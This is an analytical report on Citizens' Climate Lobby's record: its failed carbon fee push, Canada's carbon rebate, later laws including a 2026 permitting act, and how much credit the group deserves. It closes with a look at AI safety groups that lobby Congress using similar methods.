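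The count of 49 votes also came from Whitehouse, one of the plan's main promoters. Tester had been publicly sceptical less than three weeks earlier. Senators who knew that Manchin would block the plan could promise their votes at little risk, and no roll-call vote was held to test the count.

### What the volunteers did in 2021

CCL devoted nearly all its effort to the reconciliation bill. By mid-November its volunteers had held 944 lobby meetings that year and had scheduled meetings with another 268 offices in a single week. With help from friends and relatives, they had also contacted Congress and the president more than 165,000 times, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Climate advocates gather with carbon pricing still in play for reconciliation bill* (2021). Danny Richter, who then ran CCL's government affairs, told volunteers to be a "knee brace" for Democratic senators who might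 weaken.

CCL also put pressure on Manchin in West Virginia. On its website, it asked residents to email their senator because "only West Virginians can persuade" the state's senators. Two of its organisers placed opinion pieces in the state's press, according to CCL's *CCL Lobbies Congress As Senate Mulls Carbon Pricing*. One piece argued that a carbon price would save coal miners' jobs by making it worthwhile to use carbon capture, a technology Manchin favoured, at coal plants. This followed CCL's method of starting from the legislator's own interests, but it didn't persuade Manchin.

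CCL's structure was a poor fit for this fight. It trains people to lobby in every district, but by November 2021 it needed the vote of one senator, Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a state with fewer than two million people. Volunteers in the other 49 states could help keep their own senators' support, but they weren't Manchin's constituents, and CCL's theory is that senators listen to their own constituents.

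Citizens' Climate Lobby (CCL) told its members that November that the support in Congress wouldn't have existed without their work over the previous decade. That is plausible for some of the 49. But Whitehouse had promoted carbon pricing for years, and Wyden needed money for a very expensive bill. Nobody has shown that a senator joined the 49 because of CCL. In 2023 CCL said its policy had come "incredibly close" to passing in 2022. The votes were close if Whitehouse counted correctly, but Manchin, whose vote was decisive, never publicly moved towards supporting the policy.

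### Tax credits and a methane charge

Manchin rejected the whole package in December 2021. E&E News' *Manchin burns climate package. What happens now?* quotes John Yarmuth, a cosponsor of CCL's bill who chaired the House Budget Committee, calling Manchin's reasons "complete BS". In July 2022, Manchin and the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, unexpectedly agreed on a smaller bill, the Inflation Reduction Act. It contained $369 billion for measures to cut emissions, according to Carbon Brief's *What Joe Biden's landmark climate bill means for climate change* (2022), and much of that was in tax credits for clean energy.

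The act took this form because Manchin would vote for it. The credits had been in the Democrats' plans from the start, and they made clean energy cheaper without raising fuel prices. The Carbon Tax Center, which campaigns for a carbon tax, called the act in some ways the "antithesis of carbon pricing" but still considered it a landmark. CCL backed the bill at once, although it left out the policy the group had spent thirteen years on. In *CCL celebrates historic climate agreement, urges passage in Congress* (2022), the group said it was "enthusiastically supportive" of the bill.

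The act did put a price on one greenhouse gas. It charged oil and gas facilities for escaped methane, the main component of natural gas. The Sierra Club's *Senate Democrats Make the Final Push to Build Back Better* describes the charge as a fallback after Manchin's refusal in October 2021, although House Democrats had already put it in their package by September. The charge rose to $1,500 a ton. The Sierra Club counts a ton of methane as doing as much harm as 86 tons of carbon dioxide. At that ratio, the charge equals about $17 per ton of carbon dioxide, close to the starting price of the carbon fee that failed.

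A methane fee was easier to pass because it fell on one industry and did not appear on household bills. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil companies' trade association, still campaigned against it, and a Texas Democrat lobbied Manchin to remove it, according to E&E News' *What to watch as Senate takes up reconciliation bill*. To win Manchin over, Democrats paired the fee with $775 million to help companies cut their leaks.

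In March 2025, before the government had collected any of the charge, Congress and President Trump cancelled the regulation that put it into effect. The tax and spending law of July 2025 then delayed the charge itself until 2034 (Windorf and Ye 2026, *Carbon Pricing Proposals in the 119th Congress*). The charge is still law, but it will start only if future Congresses leave it unchanged.

### Canada's carbon rebate

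Canada has tested something close to CCL's policy. Canadians who had attended CCL's first Washington conference set up a national branch in 2011, which backed carbon pricing with the money returned to households. In April 2019 Justin Trudeau's Liberal government began charging C$20 per tonne of emissions from fuels in provinces without an adequate carbon price, and by April 2024 the charge had risen to C$80. About 90% of the revenue went back to households, and a family of four in Ontario got C$1,120 that year. The Parliamentary Budget Officer, Canada's independent fiscal watchdog, calculated that most households received more than they paid in the charge itself.

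Dividends did not make Canada's consumer carbon charge politically durable. Supporters of dividends argue that most families come out ahead and will defend the payment as they would a pension, but Canadian families did not do so. The charge survived the 2019 and 2021 elections, but the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, then campaigned nationally against it with the slogan "axe the tax". In October 2023 Justin Trudeau's Liberal government, which had created the charge, paused it on heating oil, signalling to every other household that it was a burden worth escaping. Mark Carney succeeded Trudeau in March 2025 and cut the consumer charge to zero from 1 April to help the Liberals win the election, which they did four weeks later.

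Matto Mildenberger and colleagues surveyed Canadians five times, before, during and after the introduction of the carbon charge, and found that people often underestimated their rebate or didn't know about it. Telling them the true amount did not raise support, and may have lowered it among Conservative voters. Party affiliation explained people's views of the rebate better than the amount they received.

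A defender of CCL's design could reply that Canada paid its rebates too rarely. Until 2022 people received them through their annual tax return, so drivers saw the charge at every fill-up but the rebate only once a year. CCL's bill would have sent money every month. Opposition still grew after Canada moved to quarterly payments in 2022, but the prices of nearly everything were rising at the time, which would have reduced support for any visible charge on fuel.

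Carney kept Canada's separate carbon price on large industrial emitters. Households receive no dividend from it, and few voters notice it. If dividends made a carbon price last, the consumer charge should have survived instead.

### Why the American campaign failed

Party polarisation explains why the carbon fee needed every Democrat. The bill went from four Republican supporters across the two chambers to none, and without Republican support it could pass only through reconciliation in a Congress that Democrats controlled. Democrats did control Congress in 2021, but the plan failed within their own party. Polarisation made it inevitable that a Democrat such as Senator Joe Manchin would hold a deciding vote, but it did not determine what he would object to.

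Opposition from fossil fuel companies is harder to assess. Manchin came from a coal state, and Carbon Brief calls him a coal "baron". Yet Energy Connects' *Democrats Prep Carbon Tax Option to Pay for Spending Bill* reports that the American Petroleum Institute and the Chamber of Commerce had both endorsed a price on carbon. They generally wanted it to replace existing regulations, a trade that Whitehouse ruled out. A company risks nothing by endorsing a policy on terms the other side has already rejected, so the endorsements shouldn't count for much. Still, the industry openly fought the methane charge, which became law anyway, so industry opposition alone can't explain why the carbon fee failed.

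Dislike of visible costs is the explanation that best fits the evidence. Manchin gave it as his reason, and the same worry lay behind Biden's tax promise and the gasoline exemption. Wyden cited failed attempts at carbon pricing in Washington state, where people "were left with fear" of bills they couldn't pay. Americans for Tax Reform, an anti-tax group, used that fear by publicising an estimate that a $20 tax would cost the poorest fifth of households nearly 1% of their income. The estimate predated Wyden's plan and its rebates. The dividend was supposed to address these concerns, but voters have to believe in a payment they haven't received yet, and many Canadians remained unconvinced even after the money arrived.

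CCL may also have held on to one request for too long. By 2021 the Democrats had moved on. Sobczyk and colleagues wrote that carbon pricing had once been every climate advocate's catch-all policy but had "fallen from the political picture" since the 2020 election, partly because progressives thought it would hurt poor families. At CCL's conference that November, its executive director, Mark Reynolds, praised volunteers' persistence, thanking them for not listening to the experts, reporters and elected officials who had said a carbon price couldn't be done, a forecast that had turned out to be right.

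Persisting with the carbon fee had advantages. When the Senate unexpectedly reopened the subject, CCL had thousands of people who could explain the policy and a bill with dozens of cosponsors. A group that had switched to tax credits in 2020 would have had neither. Switching might not have gained it much either, since the credits passed without CCL giving up its main request. The stronger criticism is that volunteers spent years asking Republican offices for a cosponsorship that almost none would give, when smaller requests might have produced some agreement. CCL had begun making such requests by 2020, but the carbon fee remained its main one.

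### How the carbon fee lost first place

CCL changed course in two steps. In December 2022 it widened its agenda but kept carbon pricing first on the list, and in the autumn of 2023 it was still asking supporters to find cosponsors for the reintroduced bill. By the summer lobby day of June 2024, permitting reform and the PROVE IT Act had replaced the carbon fee as its main requests.

CCL seems not to have announced the second step, but it was probably a response to the new Congress. Republicans had taken control of the House in January 2023, and the new bill had no Republican cosponsors and a third as many Democratic ones as the previous bill. Permitting reform interested both parties, so a lobby that wanted to pass something in that Congress had little reason to spend its best half-hour of the year on a carbon fee.

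Windorf and Ye count five broad carbon pricing bills in the current Congress as of February 2026, plus three for single industries, and find that none has clear momentum. CCL's old bill isn't among them. Two of the five are economy-wide carbon taxes. One, from the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, would start at $75 a ton and give most of the revenue to low- and middle-income households. The other, from Fitzpatrick and the Democrat Salud Carbajal, would start at $40, abolish federal fuel taxes and put three-quarters of the revenue in a fund mainly for infrastructure. Fitzpatrick's bill is the only one of the five with a Republican sponsor, and it lacks the universal dividend that CCL thought would appeal to conservatives.

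Citizens' Climate Lobby (CCL) still includes carbon pricing in its 2026 policy commitments. In recent lobbying, however, it has asked Congress for a foreign pollution fee, a charge on imports based on the pollution from making them. In November 2025, CCL's lobbying described the fee as "an idea with bipartisan interest" that uses trade policy to cut pollution.

A foreign pollution fee is roughly the border charge from the old bill without the domestic fee and dividend. It is easier to sell to Republicans because it looks like a tariff and protects American factories, many of which emit less than their foreign competitors. Importers would probably pass some of the cost on to customers, but the fee wouldn't appear on a gasoline receipt. It would also do much less to cut pollution. The owners of American power plants, cars and furnaces would pay nothing, so the fee would give them no reason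 to pollute less.

When Democrats considered a border charge in 2021, some worried that it could run into legal trouble at the World Trade Organization unless American companies paid a carbon fee too. CCL's original bill avoided this problem by charging both imports and American companies. By July 2026, CCL's lobby day requests no longer included even the fee on imports.

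## The laws that passed and how much credit the volunteers can claim

While the carbon fee was failing, Congress passed other bills that CCL had lobbied for. By late 2024 the group was telling donors about "6 bipartisan bills signed into law" (Citizens' Climate Lobby, 2024). But every group that lobbied for a popular bill can claim credit for it afterwards. CCL's volunteers deserve credit only for what would have turned out differently without them, which nobody can observe directly. The available clues are how close the vote was, who else wanted the bill, and whether anyone in Congress says CCL changed their mind.

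### Two bills that nearly everyone liked

The Growing Climate Solutions Act helps farmers and foresters store carbon in their land and sell credits for it. Mike Braun, the Indiana Republican who co-founded the Senate's climate caucus, sponsored it with Debbie Stabenow, a Michigan Democrat. The Senate passed it 92 to 8 in June 2021, and it became law in December 2022 as part of a large spending package. Citizens' Climate Lobby said its volunteers had "played a key role in enlisting bipartisan support" since the bill was first introduced in the previous Congress.

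CCL's volunteers may well have brought in some early cosponsors. But the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *US Chamber Applauds Senate Passage of the Growing Climate Solutions Act* shows that big business wanted the bill too, because companies that had promised to cut their emissions needed credits to buy. The bill got 92 votes, 32 more than it needed to overcome a filibuster, so it would almost certainly have passed the Senate without CCL.

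CCL's claim to credit for the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law to speed up the licensing of nuclear reactors, is weaker still. The Senate passed it 88 to 2, so it didn't need much lobbying. Conservative volunteers had asked for the bill by name that March, and the vote came a week after CCL's June lobby day. CCL celebrated the result in *Our 2024 Lobby Day made a difference* (2024).

The same lobby day produced better evidence on a much smaller scale. CCL's secondary requests were for support of two obscure bills, one on tree seedlings and one on conservation advice for farmers. CCL reports that the bills gained 14 new cosponsors from both parties in the following days and weeks. Few other groups were likely lobbying for seedlings that month, so CCL's 442 meetings are a plausible cause. The evidence would be stronger if CCL had also reported how quickly the bills were gaining cosponsors before June.

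### The clean energy tax credits in 2025

In 2025 CCL was trying to limit a defeat. Republicans began the year talking about repealing the whole Inflation Reduction Act, and the House passed a bill to quickly end most of its clean energy tax credits. The Senate's version was milder, giving new wind and solar projects a year to start construction and still qualify. Three Republican senators, Joni Ernst, Chuck Grassley and Lisa Murkowski, also got rid of a last-minute tax on wind and solar.

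CCL volunteers made 2,793 calls to senators in the three days before the vote, or about 28 per senator, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Senate passes bill cutting clean energy tax credits*. They had contacted congressional offices more than 61,000 times since January. In *Our takeaways after Congress passed this bad-for-climate bill*, Winchester (2025) quotes Jennifer Tyler telling volunteers that CCL's advocacy took the extra tax "off the table" and that the Senate had changed direction "largely because constituents like you were making our voices heard".

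CCL supports this with an estimate by Jesse Jenkins, an energy modeller at Princeton, that the Senate bill was about 25% less bad for the climate and household energy costs than the House bill. The estimate measures the difference between the two bills, but CCL's account uses it as if it measured the effect of CCL's phone calls. Wind and solar companies had their own reasons to fight the tax, and so did Ernst and Grassley, the senators from Iowa, which produces a lot of wind power.

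The fight over the Treasury's rules for the credits provides slightly better evidence. Grassley and John Curtis took the side that CCL's volunteers had urged in July. When the Treasury published the rules on 15 August, Politico reported that they did not go as far as some in the industry had feared, and mentioned the two senators' pushback. *After Lobby Day, Congress is listening* (Winchester, 2025) presents this as a sign of real impact. Politico's report supports the claim that the senators influenced the Treasury, but nobody outside CCL seems to have said that CCL influenced the senators.

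Tyler's main lesson for volunteers was that party pressure on a reconciliation bill is almost insurmountable, and that a group like CCL has a better chance with bills that need both parties.

### The Fix Our Forests Act

This wildfire bill has moved slowly. The Senate Agriculture Committee approved it 18 to 5 on 21 October 2025, Citizens' Climate Lobby (CCL) reported. CCL volunteers had aimed letters and opinion pieces at the senators they thought would decide the vote. But all 12 Republicans on the committee voted yes, a majority of the 23 votes cast, so the bill would have passed the committee without any of the six Democrats who joined them. Those Democrats may matter more if the full Senate votes, because the bill will need 60 votes there and therefore support from both parties.

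In July 2026, nine months later, CCL's volunteers were still asking Congress to advance the bill. It had not become law, so CCL could claim at most progress in committee.

### Nine weeks from introduction to signature

The 2026 permitting law is by far the largest measure CCL has helped promote since it stopped putting the carbon fee first. From 2023 to September 2026, CCL volunteers held 2,071 meetings mainly about permitting and sent Congress more than 68,500 messages on permitting or related bills, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *BAAJA House* (2026).

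These totals come to only about one meeting a year and three messages a month for each member of Congress. CCL's campaign for a carbon price had generated more than twice as many messages in 2021 alone and still failed, so the volume of messages is a poor guide to whether a campaign will work.

Republican senators Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee and Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse negotiated the bill for months and introduced it on 30 September 2026. CCL endorsed it two days later. Winchester (2026) reports in *CCL endorses Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* that Tyler said the bill contained ideas volunteers had been lobbying for since 2022.

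Congress acted in the "lame duck" weeks between the November elections and the day newly elected members take their seats. The Senate held three votes on ending debate, each needing 60 supporters. The *BAAJA Vote Tracker*, from No Dirty Data Center Deal, a campaign against the bill, recorded the results.

| Date | Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | Senate, first vote to end debate | 73 | 25 |
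| 16 November | Senate, second vote to end debate | 70 | 27 |
| 18 November | Senate, final vote to end debate | 65 | 31 |
| 19 November | Senate passes the bill | 62 | 33 |
| 1 December | House passes the bill | 249 | 176 |

In the House, 202 Republicans, 46 Democrats and one independent voted for the bill, while 165 Democrats and 11 Republicans voted against it, according to KBFT's *Roll Call* (2026). President Trump signed it two days later.

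### What the law changes

Big energy projects often need approval from several federal agencies, and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires the agencies to study the environmental effects first. Recent full reviews took 4.2 years on average and ran to about 1,700 pages, according to White House economists. EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026) sets out many of the new rules:

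- Agencies must finish a full environmental impact statement within two years, and a shorter environmental assessment within one.
- After an impact statement, agencies that took part in it have 90 days to decide on any remaining permits. Other agencies have 120 days.
- Anyone who wants to challenge certain Clean Water Act approvals in court must sue within 150 days.
- Large computing facilities, including those that train and run AI, must pay all the power line costs assigned to them.
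- The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate electricity market, has 18 months to write a single rule on planning power plants and transmission lines together.

The law also changes Section 106 of the National Historic Preservation Act, which made federal agencies consult Native American tribes about projects that might damage places important to the tribes. *Affordability and jobs act passes Senate* (Huntington, 2026) reports that the law removes that duty for certain projects.

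CCL cares most about the power lines. Wind farms need lines to carry their electricity, and CCL says the American transmission network is growing by 1% a year, while the country needs about three times its present capacity by 2050. CCL also estimates that clean energy makes up 90% of the queue for permits. If so, a law that speeds up every kind of project should mostly help clean ones. But that share doesn't measure emissions, and one large gas export terminal could offset the benefit of many small solar farms.

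### The effect on emissions

The most detailed published figures come from the research firm Rhodium Group. *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA* (King, Bower and colleagues, 2026) models the main parts of the bill as the senators first introduced it and compares the results with those under current policy, using several sets of assumptions.

They found that the bill would add 17 to 249 gigawatts of clean power by 2040. It would nearly triple the rate at which companies build transmission lines between regions. Annual greenhouse gas emissions in 2040 would be 5 million to 148 million tons lower, and the total reduction could reach 1.5 billion tons.

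The United States emits roughly six billion tons a year, so Rhodium's estimated reductions for 2040 range from less than 0.1% to about 2.5% of today's emissions. The largest estimated cumulative reduction equals about three months of emissions. Citizens' Climate Lobby says the law "will significantly reduce" emissions, which is a fair description of the top of Rhodium's range but not of the bottom, which is close to zero.

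Rhodium also expects the bill to raise exports of liquefied natural gas by 8–15%, on top of the rapid growth already under way. US emissions totals don't normally include gas burned in other countries, but the extra exports could raise global emissions if they compete with wind and solar abroad, or lower them if they replace coal.

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, tried to negotiate changes that would let it support the bill, but the senators didn't accept most of them. NRDC's *BAAJA Electric Sector Modeling* (2026) still grants that the transmission reforms could bring "modest potential emissions benefits". It argues that other modellers paid too little attention to tariffs and to the Trump administration's deliberate obstruction of wind projects. It also says they credited the bill with benefits that an existing FERC rule on regional planning might have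 delivered anyway.

But NRDC's pessimistic scenario doesn't show that the law will raise emissions. It assumes cheaper gas and more demand from data centres, which NRDC concedes may not be entirely due to the bill, and NRDC didn't run the same scenario without the bill for comparison. Oil Change International, an anti-fossil-fuel group, is far more hostile in *BAAJA's Epic Climate Fail* (2026), which it updated after Rhodium's study came out.

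CCL cites three studies that predict lower emissions. One is from Rhodium. Resources for the Future's *Projected Effects of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* covers only the power sector. The third, *What the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Means* (2026), is a white paper from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy. CCL says it reviewed the available modelling before it endorsed the bill on 2 October. But the Columbia paper appeared on 27 October and Rhodium's on 2 November, so CCL must have relied on earlier work or taken some of the climate benefit on trust.

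The effect on household costs is also uncertain. King and colleagues estimate that the bill would save the average household $50–78 on electricity in 2040. White House economists put the saving at $178–251, more than three times as much. Rhodium Group's *The Impact of Permitting Reform on State-level Residential Electricity Prices and Bills* (2026) projects that average residential electricity prices would be 3–4% lower in 2035.

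### The case against the law

Many environmental groups fought the bill, including Earthjustice Action, the League of Conservation Voters and the Union of Concerned Scientists. One opponent reacted to the House vote with the phrase "Death Sentence for Our Planet", which Common Dreams (2026) used in its headline. Sierra Club (2026) complained that senators had negotiated the bill behind closed doors and that it had gone through the lame-duck session "without any hearings, debate, or amendments". That description is too strong for the Senate, which spent ten days on the bill, but the process was very fast for a law that rewrote so many environmental rules.

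House Democratic leaders objected that the bill "guts" NEPA, undermines tribal sovereignty and eliminates judicial review, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026). They also pointed out that it doesn't guarantee that the Trump administration will follow through on low-carbon projects. This last objection is the most damaging to CCL's case, because a two-year deadline for reviewing a wind farm doesn't help much if the government then refuses the permit, and gas pipelines don't face the same hostility.

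Tribes had the most specific complaint, because they were losing a right to be consulted. Mark Macarro, president of the National Congress of American Indians, said Congress had made a choice "at the expense of Tribal Nations". Senator Alex Padilla of California warned that the bill could allow developers to destroy sacred places without giving tribes adequate legal recourse. His colleague Adam Schiff proposed an amendment to remove the changes to the preservation law. Thirty-six other senators supported it, but the final bill kept the changes.

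CCL lists tribal leaders among the prominent local people whose support it seeks, and its page on the bill describes good permitting as a way for communities to "weigh in early". But the bill it endorsed took consultation away from tribes, and their largest national organisation objected to it. CCL responds that it doesn't support every provision and that the climate benefits "far outweigh" the drawbacks. That may be right on emissions, but tribes bear much of the harm and had little say in the trade-off.

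Margie Alt, who directs the Climate Action Campaign, said the law included important grid reforms but was "not the climate or energy affordability bill we need and deserve" (Levy, 2026, *CAC Decries BAAJA Passage, Charts the Path Ahead*). CCL also thought the bill was flawed, but disagreed with Alt about whether a better one was likely to come along.

### Does a compromise last?

CCL's main defence of the compromise is that both parties will leave it alone. "This bill's bipartisanship makes it durable," Tyler said when CCL endorsed it, "even as political winds shift." The Inflation Reduction Act, which one party passed and the other cut back, gives her claim some support. So does the Energy Policy Act of 2005, a major overhaul of federal permitting. As King and colleagues note, it passed with wide support from both parties, and Congress has made only smaller changes since.

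The new law had less bipartisan support than its name suggests, though. About 95% of the House Republicans who voted supported it, compared with 22% of Democrats, and Democratic leaders opposed it. Schiff has already said he sees opportunities to improve protections for tribes in the next Congress. A future Democratic majority might keep the rules on power lines and try to undo others.

The benefits can also disappear without any change in the law. Tyler's argument is about whether Congress will repeal it, but most of the climate benefit depends on the agencies that issue permits. If a president can stall wind farms for four years even with the new deadlines, the law won't do what CCL wanted it for.

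### Would it have passed without CCL?

The bill had far more powerful backers than CCL, including the President and the US Chamber of Commerce. The White House celebrated its passage within hours in *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026), and Speaker Mike Johnson claimed it as a Republican achievement of his own in *House Passes Historic Permitting Reform Legislation* (2026). *Permitting Bill Clears Congress Amid Deep Divisions* (Gearino and Lavelle, 2026) reports that both clean energy and fossil fuel advocates supported it. Republican members of Congress had little need for climate volunteers to persuade them to vote for faster permits.

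If CCL made a difference, it was probably among Democrats. The bill couldn't pass without some of them, and the environmental groups they usually listen to mostly opposed it. On 16 November, 21 members of the Senate's Democratic caucus voted to end debate, according to Common Dreams' *21 Senate Democrats Join GOP to End Debate* (2026). Without them the bill would have had 49 votes, 11 short of the 60 it needed. A Democrat who wanted to vote yes could point out that CCL, a climate group with members in the state, favoured the bill.

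But the margins make it unlikely that CCL decided the outcome. In the final Senate vote to end debate, 65 senators voted yes, five more than needed, so at least six of them would have had to vote the other way without CCL. In the House, at least 37 supporters would have had to vote no without CCL, a number equal to most of the 46 Democrats who voted for the bill.

The shift in Senate votes doesn't help CCL's case either. The bill lost 11 supporters between 9 November, when CCL's volunteers were on Capitol Hill, and its final passage. Senators often vote to start a debate on a bill they don't intend to support, so some of the 11 may never have been in favour. Still, there is no sign that senators moved towards CCL's position during the weeks when it lobbied hardest, and no member seems to have said publicly that CCL was the reason for a vote.

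CCL might instead have influenced the bill before the senators introduced it. Its volunteers had been asking for more transmission lines for years, and a permitting bill written only for Republicans might have included much less on transmission. CCL says a failed 2024 permitting bill also included transmission measures it had lobbied for. But Heinrich and Whitehouse had good reasons of their own to insist on transmission lines, and nobody has published an account of the negotiations in which CCL had a role.

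Without CCL, then, the same law would most likely have passed, perhaps with a few more Democratic votes against it. There is a small chance that it passed only because of CCL's work over several years. In that case, CCL also shares responsibility for what tribes lost. Wizipan Garriot, president of the Indigenous rights group NDN Collective, had urged the House to reject the bill so that the next Congress could write one in consultation with tribes.

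### Climate or method

The law is probably a modest success for the climate. Even Rhodium's least favourable scenario shows a small cut in American emissions, and NRDC, a hostile critic, accepts that the transmission reforms could help. The gain could still vanish if the administration keeps blocking wind power or if the extra gas exports displace clean energy abroad.

Less than three years after CCL made permitting a higher priority than the carbon fee, Congress passed a permitting law with votes from both parties. This is better evidence that CCL chose the right request than that its way of asking works. CCL read Congress correctly and had trained volunteers ready when the vote came, but the law's passage doesn't show whether their courtesy and patience changed any votes.

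### What outside evaluators have found

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, published *Citizens' Climate Lobby / Citizens' Climate Education* in 2016, and no comparably detailed outside evaluation of CCL seems to have followed. Giving What We Can called CCL one of the most promising climate advocacy groups it had looked at, but gave the evidence for CCL's effectiveness one point out of five. CCL had no recognised policy successes at the time. Giving What We Can thought this might be partly because CCL's dealings with congressional offices were confidential.

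They placed some weight on the record of RESULTS, the group CCL was modelled on. By an earlier estimate, RESULTS had secured about $240 in public money for tuberculosis for every dollar it spent. That suggests the method can work, but foreign aid to fight a disease has fewer organised opponents than a tax on fossil fuels.

The evaluators' cost estimates depend heavily on guesses about CCL's chance of success and its share of the credit. They estimated that CCL would save a life for about $147 if it were certain to win a carbon price within five years and deserved all the credit. If it had a 10% chance of winning and deserved 10% of the credit, the cost rose a hundredfold, to $14,674. They also warned that the United States might adopt a large climate policy anyway, as it did in 2022.

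A similar calculation for the permitting law shows why paying for a small chance of making a difference can be worthwhile. Suppose CCL's two bodies spent $5 million a year between 2023 and September 2026, and half of that, a little over $9 million in total, went to permitting. If the work raised the bill's chance of passing by one percentage point, and the law saves Rhodium's maximum of 1.5 billion tons, CCL prevented 15 million tons on average, at about 60 cents a ton. Rhodium's lowest figure for 2040 is one-thirtieth of its highest. If the total saving is smaller by the same factor, the cost is nearly $20 a ton. The one percentage point is invented, and the calculation ignores the value of the volunteers' time, which Giving What We Can thought would raise CCL's true costs at least tenfold.

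Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, also studied climate charities and recommended two that work on policy, the Clean Air Task Force and the Coalition for Rainforest Nations (*New research on effective climate charities*). Its choice of these two groups isn't a finding against CCL.

### Ranking the claims

CCL's part in founding the House Climate Solutions Caucus is better supported than any of its claims about legislation. The table ranks the claims from strongest to weakest by the evidence that CCL made a difference, regardless of how important the result was.

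| Claimed success | Evidence for CCL's influence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 14 cosponsors for two small bills, 2024 | They signed soon after 442 meetings, and few others were likely to be asking | CCL's own count, with no earlier rate for comparison |
| Milder Treasury rules on tax credits, August 2025 | Two senators did what volunteers had asked, and Politico mentioned their pushback | Both may have acted for their own reasons |
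| Removal of the extra wind and solar tax, July 2025 | 2,793 calls in three days asked for it | Two of the three senators behind the change represent a wind state |
| The 2026 permitting law | Years of lobbying, and a possible effect on wavering Democrats | Powerful backers, votes to spare and no testimony from members |
| Growing Climate Solutions Act, 2021–2022 | Volunteers sought cosponsors from the start | Passed the Senate 92–8 with business support |
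| ADVANCE Act, 2024 | Volunteers asked for it in March and the Senate passed it in June | Passed the Senate 88–2 |
| Fix Our Forests Act | Local letters before a committee vote | Republicans alone had enough votes in committee, and it had not become law by July 2026 |

CCL could improve this evidence without revealing what any aide said in private. It knows how often its volunteers met each office about permitting, and the votes are public. It could check whether the Democrats it met most often were more likely to support the bill than Democrats from similar districts whom it rarely met. Friendly offices accept more meetings, which would explain some of any difference, so CCL would also need to account for each member's position in 2023, when the lobbying began, which its meeting notes should record.

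## What AI safety groups have taken up

American groups that campaign for government action on advanced AI now do several things that CCL does. They set up local groups, train volunteers to meet congressional offices and, in one case, bring people to Capitol Hill for a few days to make a shared set of requests. There is almost no public evidence that they copied CCL. No AI safety group, staff member or funder appears to have named CCL as a model. RESULTS, the anti-poverty lobby where CCL's founder learned the method, comes up slightly more often.

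### Who has mentioned RESULTS

The clearest reference came from an advocate who complained that nobody was turning the public's wish for AI regulation into pressure on politicians. The advocate wanted someone to found an AI version of Results Australia, whose volunteers deal directly with politicians and do little else. PauseAI, an international group that wants to halt development of the most advanced AI, seemed to the advocate to focus on protests and the media.

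When one person recommended the RESULTS method, Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in 2023, replied that his group already did something like it. He said protests were only a small part of PauseAI's work, and he thought most of its results had come from volunteers quietly lobbying politicians. He had built an email tool and run workshops to help the volunteers. He cited Greenpeace as his precedent for combining protest with lobbying and did not say that he had learned the method from RESULTS.

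*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares ControlAI, a group that briefs lawmakers, with eight British campaigns, including Results UK. The comparison was made after the fact and doesn't show that ControlAI borrowed anything from them.

References to climate campaigning in general are easier to find than references to CCL. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that in the past two years some AI safety campaigners have moved towards the strategies of other causes, such as climate advocacy. This doesn't show that they have taken up CCL's model, because climate advocacy includes both CCL's thank-you cards and protesters who glue themselves to roads.

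PauseAI's account of its strategy relies on writers about protest movements. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes explain why a movement is needed, citing Bill Moyer on the roles a movement has to fill, Mark and Paul Engler on sudden surges of mass participation, and Charles Tilly's idea that politicians notice a movement when it shows worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Tilly's list would describe a CCL lobby day quite well, but it would also describe many other campaigns.

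Much of the resemblance probably comes from shared advice about Congress. In late 2023, some AI safety volunteers looked into whether messages from constituents influence legislators. They held ten conversations with current and former congressional staff and drew on surveys by the Congressional Management Foundation, which CCL also cites to its volunteers. They recommended practices that a CCL liaison would recognise: asking for a meeting weeks ahead, making a specific request, telling a personal story, leaving a short summary and thanking the staff.

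The same volunteers found two experiments in state legislatures, in which researchers randomly chose which legislators constituents would contact. Phone calls raised support for what the constituents wanted by 12% in Michigan, and emails raised it by 20% in New Hampshire. This is better evidence than CCL has for its own meetings, because the experiments included a comparison group of legislators who weren't contacted. Members of Congress get far more calls and mail than state legislators, though, so the effect there may be smaller.

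Whatever PauseAI US, Humans in Control and the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition have in common with CCL is therefore resemblance, not documented borrowing.

### PauseAI US and its guide for beginners

PauseAI US is a separate organisation from PauseAI, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, founded and runs it. Its organising director, Felix De Simone, came from environmental campaigning. According to its 2024 staff biographies, he led grassroots campaigns in Michigan, Massachusetts and California on causes from ocean conservation to pollinators.

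De Simone says he met with about 60 state legislative offices during campaigns in Massachusetts and California. He says he helped persuade the legislatures to pass a clean energy bill and a pollinator bill, despite opposition from the fossil fuel and pesticide industries. He brought environmental lobbying experience to AI safety, but there is no sign that CCL ran any of these campaigns.

PauseAI credits De Simone with its *US Lobbying Guide*, which is for people who have never lobbied. He advises them to request a meeting four to six weeks ahead and to phone if they hear nothing within two weeks. He then has them look up the member's committees, past statements and priorities, so that they can connect AI to something the member already cares about. With a member who works on labour issues, for example, they might start with job losses.

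His sample agenda fills half an hour:

- 5 minutes for introductions and thanks
- 10 minutes to explain the problem, including a personal story
- 5 minutes for the ask
- 10 minutes of questions about the member's views and priorities

CCL's teams make their request early, ask questions, and then repeat the request. On De Simone's agenda, the visitors talk for ten minutes before they ask for anything, so an aide who is called away early could miss the request. The later request makes sense because volunteers can't usefully ask for a position on a danger the aide has never heard of. Every congressional aide has heard of climate change, but De Simone found in late 2024 that many offices first heard about losing control of AI when he brought it up.

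In the sample request, the volunteer asks the member to cosponsor a bill requiring evaluations of powerful AI systems. If there is no suitable bill, De Simone suggests asking the member to make AI safety a priority and talk to colleagues. An office could agree to this second request without doing anything a volunteer could check.

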